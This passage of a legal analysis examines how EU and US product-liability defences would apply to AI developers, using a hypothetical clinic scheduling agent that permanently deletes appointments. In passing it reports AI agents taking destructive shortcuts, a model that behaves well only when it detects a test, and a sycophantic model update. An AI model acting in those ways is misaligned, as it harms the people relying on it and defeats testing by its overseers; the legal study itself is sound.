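A card can also help the developer. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and the Astra card records a precaution that worked. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's earlier cards, lists failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions. Anthropic could cite this decline as evidence of care. But if a developer kept selling an older model for tasks that a newer one performed far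 more safely, an injured person could cite figures like these to show that the harm was avoidable.

### Is an early-stage label an admission?

The patient's lawyer could argue that a developer that calls its agent a "research preview" has admitted to expecting defects. Mark Walters made a similar argument about ChatGPT's warnings and lost. The label is weak evidence of foreseeability because it names no particular danger, which also makes it a weak warning.

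Developers use this to argue more broadly that a vague expectation of failure shouldn't be enough for liability. Everyone expects complex software to fail somehow, but developers can't guard against a failure without knowing what kind to expect. If the vague expectation were enough, they could avoid liability only by never releasing anything. This is a good argument, and it would defeat a claim based on the label alone.

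It fails in the clinic's case because the developer had measured the failure. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed the test for negligence as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. A developer with only a vague expectation of trouble can't estimate *P* or name the precaution whose burden is *B*, but the clinic's developer could do both.

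A clinic that uses the agent on 250 days a year should expect 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25 destructive shortcuts a year. Suppose each costs the clinic and its patients $400 on average, including the many that do little damage. The expected loss is then $500 a year per clinic. If the developer could keep deleted appointments for a month for $10 a year per clinic, and this prevented even a tenth of the loss, it would save $50 a year per clinic. The dollar figures are invented, but the precaution would still be worthwhile if the average loss were a quarter as large.

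A confirmation step might also have worked, since it eliminated destructive actions by Sol in OpenAI's tests. But a busy receptionist may approve requests without reading them, so keeping deleted records is probably safer.

The developer's argument would be stronger if the agent had instead emailed one patient's medical details to another while trying to rearrange their appointments. The deletion tests would not have revealed that danger, and keeping deleted records for a month would not have prevented it. The injured patient would need other evidence that the developer should have expected a privacy breach, such as similar incidents with other agents. The patient would also have to identify a precaution against it.

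## What does the EU's development-risk defence excuse?

The EU's development-risk defence excuses a manufacturer only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A developer that measured a failure in its own tests can't use this defence. A developer that knew of the general type of failure, but couldn't find it in its own model, probably can't either. Calling the product a "research preview" doesn't help, because the defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge.

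### From thalidomide to the 2024 directive

European lawmakers took up undiscoverable defects because of thalidomide, a sedative that a German company sold from 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, causing malformations in about 4,000 babies. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau) traces the dispute that followed. A 1976 proposal for a directive would have made manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. In 1979, the European Parliament asked for an exception. The final text, Directive 85/374 of 1985, was a compromise in which Article 7(e) gave manufacturers the defence and Article 15 let any member state remove it.

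The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law and keeps the defence, in slightly different words:

| | 1985 directive, Article 7(e) | 2024 directive, Article 11(1)(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that counts | "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" | "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" |
| Date | When the producer put the product into circulation | When the product reached the market or entered service, or while the manufacturer controlled it |
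| What nobody could discover | "the existence of the defect" | "the defectiveness" |

The word "objective" changes little, because the EU's highest court had already interpreted the old text as setting an objective standard. The new dates matter much more for software.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 excused a producer if makers of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this test would let a company escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into liability for negligence.

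The judges agreed with the Commission about what Article 7(e) means. The defence depends on scientific and technical knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", not on one industry's safety standards. The court also presumes that the manufacturer has this knowledge, whether or not it actually does. The Commission still lost because it hadn't shown that British courts would apply the Act the way it feared.

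The European Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. It left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. A European manufacturer could fairly say that it had no access to such research. That excuse is weaker now that, as Izquierdo Grau notes, companies have good machine translation.

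A system card or a public research paper is clearly accessible to an AI developer. The developer's own unpublished test results are accessible too, but a rival's presumably aren't. A start-up therefore has to answer for dangers that the largest AI companies have made public, even if no start-up of its size could run the tests that revealed them. In a negligence case, it could at least argue that a reasonable company with its resources would have missed those dangers.

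### The bottle and the blood

Courts in Germany and England have refused to excuse manufacturers who know that a danger exists but can't tell which of their products have it.

In June 1990, a nine-year-old German girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded. Splinters entered her left eye, and her sight fell to 60 percent despite an operation. The bottling company refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Staff inspected the bottles several times, a machine shone light through the base and mouth of each one, and a chamber tested them at a third more pressure than their contents would exert. The lower courts accepted that no inspection could catch every hairline crack and dismissed her claim.

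Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) reversed that decision in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995). The court reasoned that the danger of refilled bottles had long been known, so the company's failure to spot this particular crack did not excuse it. The court also held that the development-risk defence covers only dangers in a product's design, not faults that arise in production.

The English case is the High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), which concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that blood could transmit an unidentified form of hepatitis. But researchers did not identify the virus until 1988, and hospitals in England and Wales had no screening test until September 1991, so for years nobody could tell which bags of blood were infected.

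Mr Justice Burton ruled for the patients anyway. Best (2002), in *A Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, explains that Burton took "the existence of the defect" to mean the defect in general. Once reasonably accessible information anywhere in the world reveals a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk. Burton applied this even to a producer with a duty to supply, which he thought should insure itself or otherwise accept responsibility for the injuries.

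Burton doubted the BGH's distinction between design and production. The distinction matters for AI because an alignment failure is usually part of the design, so on the BGH's reasoning it could qualify for the defence. But the BGH narrowed the defence in 2013, in a case about an appliance that could explode if its fill level was too low. In a passage that Burckhardt (2013) reproduces, it held that the defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault that caused the accident. A developer would then have to show that nobody knew that AI agents built in this way sometimes take harmful shortcuts, which it could not do after several years of research papers and system cards on that subject.

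### What the new directive changes

Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive covers it, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A company that builds a developer's model into its own product is liable together with the developer if the model makes that product defective.

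The most important change to the defence is the date at which courts assess knowledge. Under the old directive, courts consider only what was known when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, they also consider what becomes known while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change it at any time, so it keeps control for as long as it offers the agent.

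Suppose a developer releases a scheduling agent in January 2027. In March, researchers publish the first paper on a type of failure. In June, the agent fails in that way and a patient is injured. Under the old rule, the developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have found the defect in January. Under the new rule, it should be liable because it controlled the agent for three months after the paper appeared.

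However, Article 11(1)(e) joins the dates with "or", so a developer might argue that it need only prove the defect was undiscoverable in January. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), rules this out. Under the bill, if a manufacturer keeps control after release, courts must use the date on which the product left its control. An agent still running on the developer's servers hasn't left its control. Courts will presumably use the date of the injury instead, since it would be strange to hold a developer responsible for knowledge that emerged after the patient fell ill. Neither text gives developers extra time to prepare a fix.

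Manufacturers can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect's cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and was within the manufacturer's control. If the new law had applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, the company could not have escaped liability by arguing that the original model was sound. Article 11(2) does not affect the development-risk defence, so OpenAI could still have tried to prove that nobody could have discovered the update's fault. This would have been hard because some of its own testers had noticed something odd.

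The new rules on evidence also make the defence harder to use. An injured person who presents a plausible case in court can demand relevant evidence the developer holds, such as test logs and incident reports. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. A developer that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.

Courts also presume a defect in three other situations:

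- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

An agent that empties a clinic's diary when asked to clear a backlog has arguably malfunctioned obviously. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the rebuttal fails, the developer can still use the development-risk defence, but it must prove that defence and may already have had to hand over documents that disprove it. The patient can't use this disclosure procedure to get test results from a rival developer, because it applies only to the parties to the lawsuit.

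### Which harm the directive covers

The directive covers the patient's injury and the resulting financial losses, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The clinic can't claim for its lost records. Excluding business property can produce odd results. In *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme*, written evidence to the German parliament, the law professor Wagner (2026) gives the example of a road accident caused by a defective product. The owner of a damaged private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a van used only for business can't.

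Wagner also identifies a larger gap concerning information. In 2021, the European Court of Justice ruled on a health column in the Austrian newspaper Krone that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A recital in the new directive confirms that information is not a product, and Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice also falls outside product liability, even if it makes someone ill.

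If Wagner is right, many people who follow a chatbot's bad advice will have to rely on contract law or prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make negligence easier to prove, but later abandoned it. This problem should not affect the clinic's patient, who was harmed because an agent deleted records, not because anyone believed what it wrote. Cases where a chatbot encourages a delusion over several months are harder to classify, because the claimant could blame the chatbot's design while the developer could blame the content of the conversations.

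### Three failures of a scheduling agent

The defence fails if the developer has documented the failure. The clinic's developer saw destructive shortcuts in 1 of 200 test runs, which shows that the defect could be discovered. The developer can't rely on its inability to predict which run would go wrong, just as the bottler couldn't rely on its inability to find the cracked bottle.

If the developer tested its agent thoroughly and saw no destructive shortcuts, it could fairly argue that its position differs from the National Blood Authority's, even if other companies had reported such shortcuts in similar agents. The Authority knew that some of its blood was infected. All copies of a model are the same, so a developer with clean test results may reasonably believe that no copy has the defect.

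The defence would probably still fail. Burton's test is whether the risk was known, and published reports about similar agents show that it was. The developer would also have to prove that more testing could not have revealed the defect, and Article 11(1)(e) makes no allowance for the cost of testing. If the agent takes a destructive shortcut in one run out of a million, and 10,000 clinics use it once a day, this will happen about once every 100 days. The developer would need about 3 million test runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the shortcut. A court might not call a developer negligent for running fewer tests, but the defect was still discoverable through testing.

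A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test is a harder case, because extra runs might never reveal the fault. AI researchers have warned about this for years, so on Burton's approach the developer would supply the agent at its own risk. A court that instead asked whether anyone could have found the defect in this particular model might excuse the developer. Burton's ruling does not bind EU courts, and the new directive does not settle which approach applies.

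The defence should succeed if the type of failure is new. For example, an infection would have been a development risk before doctors realised that blood could transmit this form of hepatitis. An AI developer could likewise be excused for the first injuries from a failure that nobody had described in any model and that no available test would have detected. The excuse would end when accessible research or incident reports revealed the danger, provided the developer still controlled the product.

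Few failures are likely to be so new that they were undiscoverable. An agent that emails one patient's medical details to another may surprise its developer, but people already know that AI agents can disclose confidential information, so the developer could not claim that the danger was undiscoverable.

### Should AI developers have this defence?

Izquierdo Grau thinks lawmakers should remove the defence for AI products, or courts should interpret it very narrowly. Otherwise, manufacturers could avoid liability by arguing that their own systems are unpredictable. On this view, everyone knows that AI can behave unpredictably, so this is an inherent risk that the manufacturer has to accept. Izquierdo Grau adds that AI systems are less unpredictable than they seem. A self-driving car, for instance, bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and those of other cars in the fleet.

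Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, whom Izquierdo Grau quotes, predicted in 2020 that the development-risk defence would "play a key role" for automated vehicles, especially if learning algorithms prove inadequate and cause avoidable accidents. Izquierdo Grau replies that they confuse having a defect with having a defect that nobody could have discovered. An algorithm that fails to avoid an avoidable accident may well be defective, but the defect may still have been discoverable.

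That reply is convincing, but the argument from unpredictability goes too far. If a warning as vague as "AI may behave unpredictably" made every later failure a known risk, AI developers could never use the defence, even for a danger that no researcher had imagined. Lawmakers may want that result, but they kept the defence without excluding AI. Courts can still interpret it narrowly by asking whether anyone had described this type of failure and whether an available test would have revealed it.

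Wagner supports keeping the defence and argues that it does little harm to victims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) excludes production faults from it, and a product isn't defective just because someone later invents a better safety technology. That leaves hardly any cases in which the defence could matter, and Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used it successfully in about 40 years of German practice. This is good evidence that the defence has not left many victims without compensation. It also suggests that developers would lose little if lawmakers removed it. But the German record consists mostly of cases about physical products, and new types of failure may be more common in AI.

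German law already excludes the defence for approved products that contain genetically modified organisms, whose risks are hard to predict. Their producers are liable even for undiscoverable defects. Izquierdo Grau's supporters could ask why AI deserves gentler treatment. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exclusion, and thinks any removal of the defence should cover every manufacturer and every kind of product. The new directive doesn't allow Germany to remove it that broadly.

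### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", so products released on that day would have fallen under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December". AI systems released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which is unclear about software. A new model released after the changeover should count as a new product, but developers and claimants may disagree about whether a substantial update to an old one does too.

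Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. The German bill kept the development-risk defence and the exception for genetically modified products.

Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill. A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, its courts will have to interpret the existing product liability act in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A victim who still loses might be able to claim compensation from the state.

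Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. Izquierdo Grau also lists French and German exclusions for blood and pharmaceutical products. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep exclusions like these if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. If Finland keeps its exclusion, an AI developer could be liable there for a defect that German law would excuse.

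A country that wants a new exclusion has to limit it to specific categories of products and show that it serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could propose an exclusion for AI agents, but it would have to explain why they differ from other software.

Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant, plans to start beta testing an app called RockerMail in mid-December, just after the changeover. Januschewsky advises other Austrian developers not to count on the delay and to release their software as if the new law already applied.

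## What does the state-of-the-art defence excuse in the United States?

In most American states, a developer isn't liable for failing to warn of a danger that a reasonable expert couldn't have discovered. It also usually isn't liable for a dangerous design if no safer one was feasible when it sold the product. Lawyers call both arguments the "state-of-the-art defence". They excuse more than the EU's development-risk defence, which never protects a manufacturer that knew of the danger. Neither argument helps the developer of the clinic's scheduling agent, because the developer had measured the agent's destructive shortcuts and could have kept deleted appointments for a month.

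### Three meanings of one phrase

A lawyer who calls the clinic's agent "state of the art" could mean that other developers also sell agents that delete records permanently, which is a claim about industry custom. The lawyer could instead mean that nobody yet knew that agents take destructive shortcuts, which is a claim about the best available knowledge. A third possible meaning is that the shortcuts were known but nobody could have prevented them at a reasonable cost, which is a claim about technical feasibility.

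Defences based on custom, knowledge and feasibility would excuse very different things. If following industry custom were a complete defence, companies could avoid liability by all being equally careless. A defence based on knowledge covers only undiscovered dangers, while one based on feasibility can excuse a danger the developer knew about from the start.

The law professor Ausness, in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, finds that courts have used "state of the art" to mean industry custom, private safety standards, government regulations, or the technical knowledge that a manufacturer could feasibly have applied. In design cases, most courts treat the state of the art as one factor among several, so a developer can prove that its product met it and still be held liable.

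### When the whole industry skips a precaution

Following industry custom is the weakest of these excuses. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugs without working radios. Other tugs had heard the storm forecast and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind in taking precautions, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

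Industry custom still counts as evidence. A jury will think worse of a developer that skipped a test all its rivals run, and better of one that did more than its rivals. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they haven't been selling agents for long, so their shared practices are weak evidence of what is reasonable.

Hand's rule also matters if a court decides that an AI system isn't a product, because the patient would then have to prove negligence. Such a claim can succeed. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing theirs, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

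### Dangers that nobody could have known

The New Jersey Supreme Court once barred manufacturers from arguing that a product's dangers had been unknowable. Its decision in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) covered six lawsuits over asbestos, some involving exposure in the 1930s. The manufacturers argued that until the 1960s, American doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile-mill workers, who breathed far more dust than people handling insulation. The judges assumed that this was true but still rejected the defence. They reasoned that an asbestos product without a warning was unsafe, regardless of what its manufacturer could have known.

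The judges also thought their rule was good policy. A manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which a sick worker can't do. Jurors would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. And the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so manufacturers that spent too little should not benefit from having failed to learn of a danger.

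The point about research applies well to AI, because developers do much of the research on how their own models fail. Ausness objects that manufacturers often depend on advances in other industries, which liability can't speed up. But he accepts that manufacturers may control the pace when a technology develops largely independently of other industries. An AI developer can test whether its agent deletes records without waiting for advances elsewhere.

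The New Jersey Supreme Court changed course two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and it turned her teeth grey. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. A manufacturer now had to warn only of dangers that it knew about, or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain. The court wrote that a warning of a possible unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The word "experimental" on an AI product likewise doesn't warn users of any specific danger.

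*Feldman* still held manufacturers to a demanding standard. They must keep up with research as an expert would, and a substantial number of complaints from doctors or consumers can require a warning before scientists have proved that the product causes the harm. The court also made the manufacturer prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available, since the manufacturer is the expert and often runs the tests.

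Lederle, the drug's manufacturer, could not have proved that for 1963. In November 1962, it had proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about stained teeth. The FDA doubted the evidence on Declomycin, and Lederle kept selling the drug without the warning until December 1963. The court ordered a new trial. An AI developer that records a failure in a system card but doesn't warn its customers would be in much the same position.

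Most courts now take *Feldman*'s approach, though Montana's highest court rejected it in 1997. Massachusetts adopted it in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about leaking silicone breast implants. Courts there had presumed that manufacturers knew every risk of their products. The state's highest court decided that the law should not demand more than people can do, and made manufacturers responsible only for risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing before sale would have revealed. Vassallo still won, because the jury had also found negligence.

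The Massachusetts rule does protect some defendants. In 2017, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the town of Westport's claim against Monsanto over PCBs, which are toxic chemicals. A contractor had used caulk containing PCBs in a school built in 1969, when the risk that the chemicals would escape from the caulk was not reasonably foreseeable.

California's rule is a little stricter. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), brought by a shipyard electrician with asbestos disease, the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to argue that a danger was unknowable. But it measured their knowledge against the best prevailing science, not what a reasonable company would have concluded. If a manufacturer reasonably decides not to warn anyone because its own tests contradict other scientists' results, it could win a negligence case and still lose a strict liability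 one.

Suppose a developer's agent passes 200 tests, and the developer decides it doesn't need a warning despite having read published reports of similar agents taking destructive shortcuts. Under *Anderson*, the test results would not excuse the missing warning if the reports had established the danger. The California Supreme Court also feared that manufacturers would write warnings too broad to be useful if any warning could defeat a claim.

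California, like Florida, has a consumer-expectation test for design defects. Allen Broussard, one of the judges in *Anderson*, thought that what the manufacturer could have known may be irrelevant under this test, but the majority left the question open. If it is irrelevant, a Californian developer could be liable for a completely new kind of failure, provided that ordinary users have clear expectations about how safe an AI agent should be.

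### How much testing is reasonable?

Unlike the EU's defence, the Massachusetts rule takes the cost of testing into account. If each test run of the scheduling agent costs $1, the 600 or so runs that would very probably reveal the 1 in 200 failure would cost about $600. A court would be unlikely to excuse a developer for skipping them to save that money.

Catching a one-in-a-million failure would take about 3 million test runs and cost $3 million. If 10,000 clinics each used the agent once a day, the failure would happen about 3.65 times a year. At an average loss of $400 per failure, the expected damage would be roughly $1,500 a year, and no reasonable developer would spend $3 million to find the problem. If each failure instead caused a $1 million injury, the expected damage would be $3.65 million a year, and the tests could pay for themselves within a year if the developer could fix what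 it found. These dollar amounts are invented, but they show why the severity of the harm affects how much testing an American court should expect.

### Dangers that nobody could have removed

A developer that knew about a danger can still argue that nobody had a practical way to remove it. The Texas Supreme Court explained how courts judge this in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980). Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a partly submerged stump in May 1973 and threw him into the water, where the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a "kill switch", which stops the motor if the driver falls out.

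Racing boats had used homemade kill switches for 30 years. An inventor had applied for a patent on a simple version in January 1973, two months before Boatland sold Bailey's boat, but witnesses said nobody could buy one until 1974. The jury did not find the boat defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the result.

The court distinguished custom, which is what manufacturers actually do, from the state of the art, which is what they could do given the science, costs and practical difficulties of the time. It also treated feasibility as a matter of degree, so a jury is more likely to find a product defective if the safer design was cheap and easy, even if no manufacturer was using it. Evidence about feasibility helps the jury decide whether the design was defective, but it isn't a separate defence that excuses a defective product.

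Under section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a **reasonable alternative design** would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person doesn't have to build a prototype, but usually needs an expert to explain why the alternative was practical when the manufacturer sold the product.

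*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) calls this test "especially demanding" and notes that courts have not widely adopted it. Most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form. A safer alternative design is still persuasive evidence in those states, so the patient's lawyer would look for one in any state.

In Texas, a plaintiff who claims a design defect must prove that a safer alternative design existed, as CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources* explains. Under the state's statute, the alternative must have been feasible with existing or reasonably achievable knowledge and must not substantially impair the product's usefulness.

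New Jersey's Products Liability Act of 1987 generally protects a manufacturer if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control, unless the product is extremely dangerous and has little or no use. A related defence covers inherent dangers that ordinary consumers recognise, but not dangers that the manufacturer could feasibly eliminate without making the product less useful, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). A developer that argued "everyone knows AI makes mistakes" would therefore still have to explain why it hadn't fixed the mistake that caused the harm.

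States also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Texas puts it on the injured person. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under New Jersey's model jury instructions, jurors in a design case assume that the manufacturer knew the accident could happen, then decide whether the manufacturer was still reasonably careful.

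### Which safer designs could the patient propose?

The patient's best proposals are the confirmation step and keeping deleted appointments for a month, because both limit the damage the agent can do.

The developer might reply that an agent with fewer powers is a different product. The Texas Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), observing that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab but would no longer be a motorcycle. This is a good reply to the claim that a scheduling agent should never change the schedule, but not to the proposal that it keep deleted records, because the agent would still do everything the clinic wants.

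The previous model is a strong alternative when an update makes a model less safe. OpenAI went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made it sycophantic, so it could hardly call the earlier version infeasible. But newer models are often safer than older ones, as Anthropic's falling failure rates for destructive actions suggest. An older model may also be much less useful, and the patient would have to show that the extra safety was worth the lost usefulness.

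The developer would also have reduced the risk by starting with a few clinics that had technical staff and reliable backups. However, a court may see this as a decision about whom to supply, not an alternative design. The argument fits better in a negligence claim, where the patient can criticise any careless decision.

Delay raises the same problem, since a later launch date isn't a design either. The patient would have a stronger argument that two more weeks of testing would have revealed the shortcuts and the developer could then have added a safeguard. The developer might cite *Boatland*, in which the Texas Supreme Court accepted that manufacturers may need time to put an invention to use. But the developer chose the launch date and can change an agent on its own servers at any time, whereas Boatland could not add a switch that nobody was selling.

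The suit over the shooting at Florida State University involves a more difficult alternative. Tiru Chabba's widow alleges that ChatGPT had no proper mechanism for passing dangerous conversations to a human reviewer (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Whether such a mechanism was feasible depends on how accurate it would have been. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, reviewers would face 50,000 false alarms a week and read many innocent people's private conversations. OpenAI could perhaps afford the staff, but a jury would also have to weigh the loss of privacy against the violence that reviewers might prevent.

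### Could an experimental model be "unavoidably unsafe"?

American law has a rule that mentions experimental products, comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. Under it, a product that nobody knows how to make safe is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly, gives a proper warning and has good reason to sell it despite the risk. The main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that was always fatal.

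Comment k also covers "new or experimental drugs" that doctors have not used long enough to be sure they are safe. A developer could argue that this describes a research preview, because the model is new, nobody can guarantee how it will behave, and some faults may appear only after many people have used it. Courts have mostly applied comment k to medical products, but its wording isn't limited to them.

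The clinic's agent would fail nearly every condition. Its danger was avoidable, since the developer could have kept copies of deleted records. Its benefit was convenience for a receptionist, which justifies a risk of serious illness much less easily than protection from rabies does. The developer also gave no proper warning. Comment k protects a seller that discloses a known risk, so the label "research preview" would not be enough for a developer that had withheld its test results.

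Courts don't always excuse drug manufacturers under comment k either. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to treat every prescription drug as unavoidably unsafe and told judges to decide case by case. But California exempts manufacturers of all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design. In both states, manufacturers must still warn of known dangers. Comment k also doesn't protect a careless manufacturer from a negligence claim.

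A stronger candidate would be an experimental model that suggests treatments for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose specialists use it after seeing its error rates, nobody knows how to reduce its errors further, and the patients have no better option. Comment k's reasoning would fit that model well. The developer would deserve protection because of the patients' need and the specific warning, and would deserve the same protection if it had called the model finished.

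### The American and European rules compared

| | Most US states | EU, 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that counts | What an expert would know or reasonable testing would reveal | The most advanced accessible knowledge |
| Cost of discovering the danger | Usually relevant | Irrelevant |
| Date of that knowledge | Usually the date of sale, with some later duties to warn | Extends through the period of the manufacturer's control |
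| Known danger, no feasible fix | Often excused if the warning was adequate | Not excused by the development-risk defence |
| Who proves the danger was undiscoverable | Varies by state | The manufacturer |

American and EU law treat known dangers differently, and this could decide many AI cases. Suppose every developer knows that agents occasionally take destructive shortcuts, but nobody can prevent them or undo the damage without making the agents useless. An American developer that warned its customers clearly would have a good chance of defeating a design claim. In the EU, the developer could not use the development-risk defence. An injured patient would win by proving that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury.

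The difference over dates may be smaller than it appears. Liability under the Texas and New Jersey statutes depends on what was feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control, and an agent running on the developer's own servers has arguably never left that control. An American court could therefore hold the developer to what it learned after release, much as the EU directive does. Sharkey reaches a similar result through the duty to warn after sale, which the *Restatement (Third)* recognises in section 10. In her view, developers can't test their models before release, document their efforts and then ignore the risks that appear in use.

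## Are products still being tested exempt from liability?

Products still being tested are usually not exempt from liability. Laws that allow testing mostly relax a regulator's requirements, and people injured by the product can still claim damages. The main gap is in product liability, which begins only when a company supplies a product or puts it to commercial use. It therefore covers a free public beta, but generally not a model that escapes from a test inside the company, so people harmed by that model have to rely on other claims.

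### Relief from regulators, not from injured people

An exemption from regulation lets a company do something without first meeting the usual official requirements, but other people don't necessarily have to bear the cost if something goes wrong. In English law, for example, learners may drive without a full licence, but in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the Court of Appeal held a learner who hit a lamp post to the standard of a competent driver. Her injured instructor recovered half his damages because he had shared control of the car.

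The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, contains the clearest rule that gives a test label legal effect. Under Article 4(3), governments may not block unfinished software that fails those requirements if the manufacturer labels it and supplies it "only for a limited period required for testing purposes". The label must be a "visible sign clearly indicating that it does not comply with this Regulation" and that it will be available only for testing. The recitals give alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. Under the recitals, the manufacturer should also assess the risks first and comply as far as it can.

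A "research preview" label would not meet these conditions, because users would not learn from it that the software fails a legal standard. Google's preview models probably would not meet them either, since Google tells software firms that they may use the models in production. Gmail's beta lasted five years, which is too long to count as a limited period. The rule also excludes safety components that other EU laws regulate, and an agent that runs entirely on a website may fall outside the Act. The Act's main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027.

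Article 4(3) limits what governments can do and does not mention damages. The sign could even help an injured person invoke the product liability directive's presumption of defect for products that break mandatory safety rules. The developer would reply that it broke no rule because Article 4(3) allowed the release, and no court has decided the point.

The EU's AI Act has a broader exemption. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to that activity, and the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the July 2026 changes.

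Two further articles cover supervised tests, and both expressly preserve liability. Article 57(12) applies to regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which a public authority oversees a developer's experiments. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties.

Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, before release. The developer needs an approved plan, but a plan usually counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the system, and its decisions must be reversible. Article 60(9) makes the developer liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes. The 2026 amendments opened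 these tests to more kinds of regulated products. A new Article 60a lets countries permit them for others, such as cars, under the same liability rule.

An ordinary scheduling agent is probably not high-risk, so its developer would not need to follow Article 60. The article's conditions still show how far a typical preview is from what EU lawmakers regard as a test. The agent that permanently deleted the clinic's appointments would have failed the reversibility condition, and nobody asked the patient for consent.

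### When a beta is placed on the market

Under Article 11(1)(a) of the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if it has not already been placed on the market. Both terms cover free products as well as paid ones.

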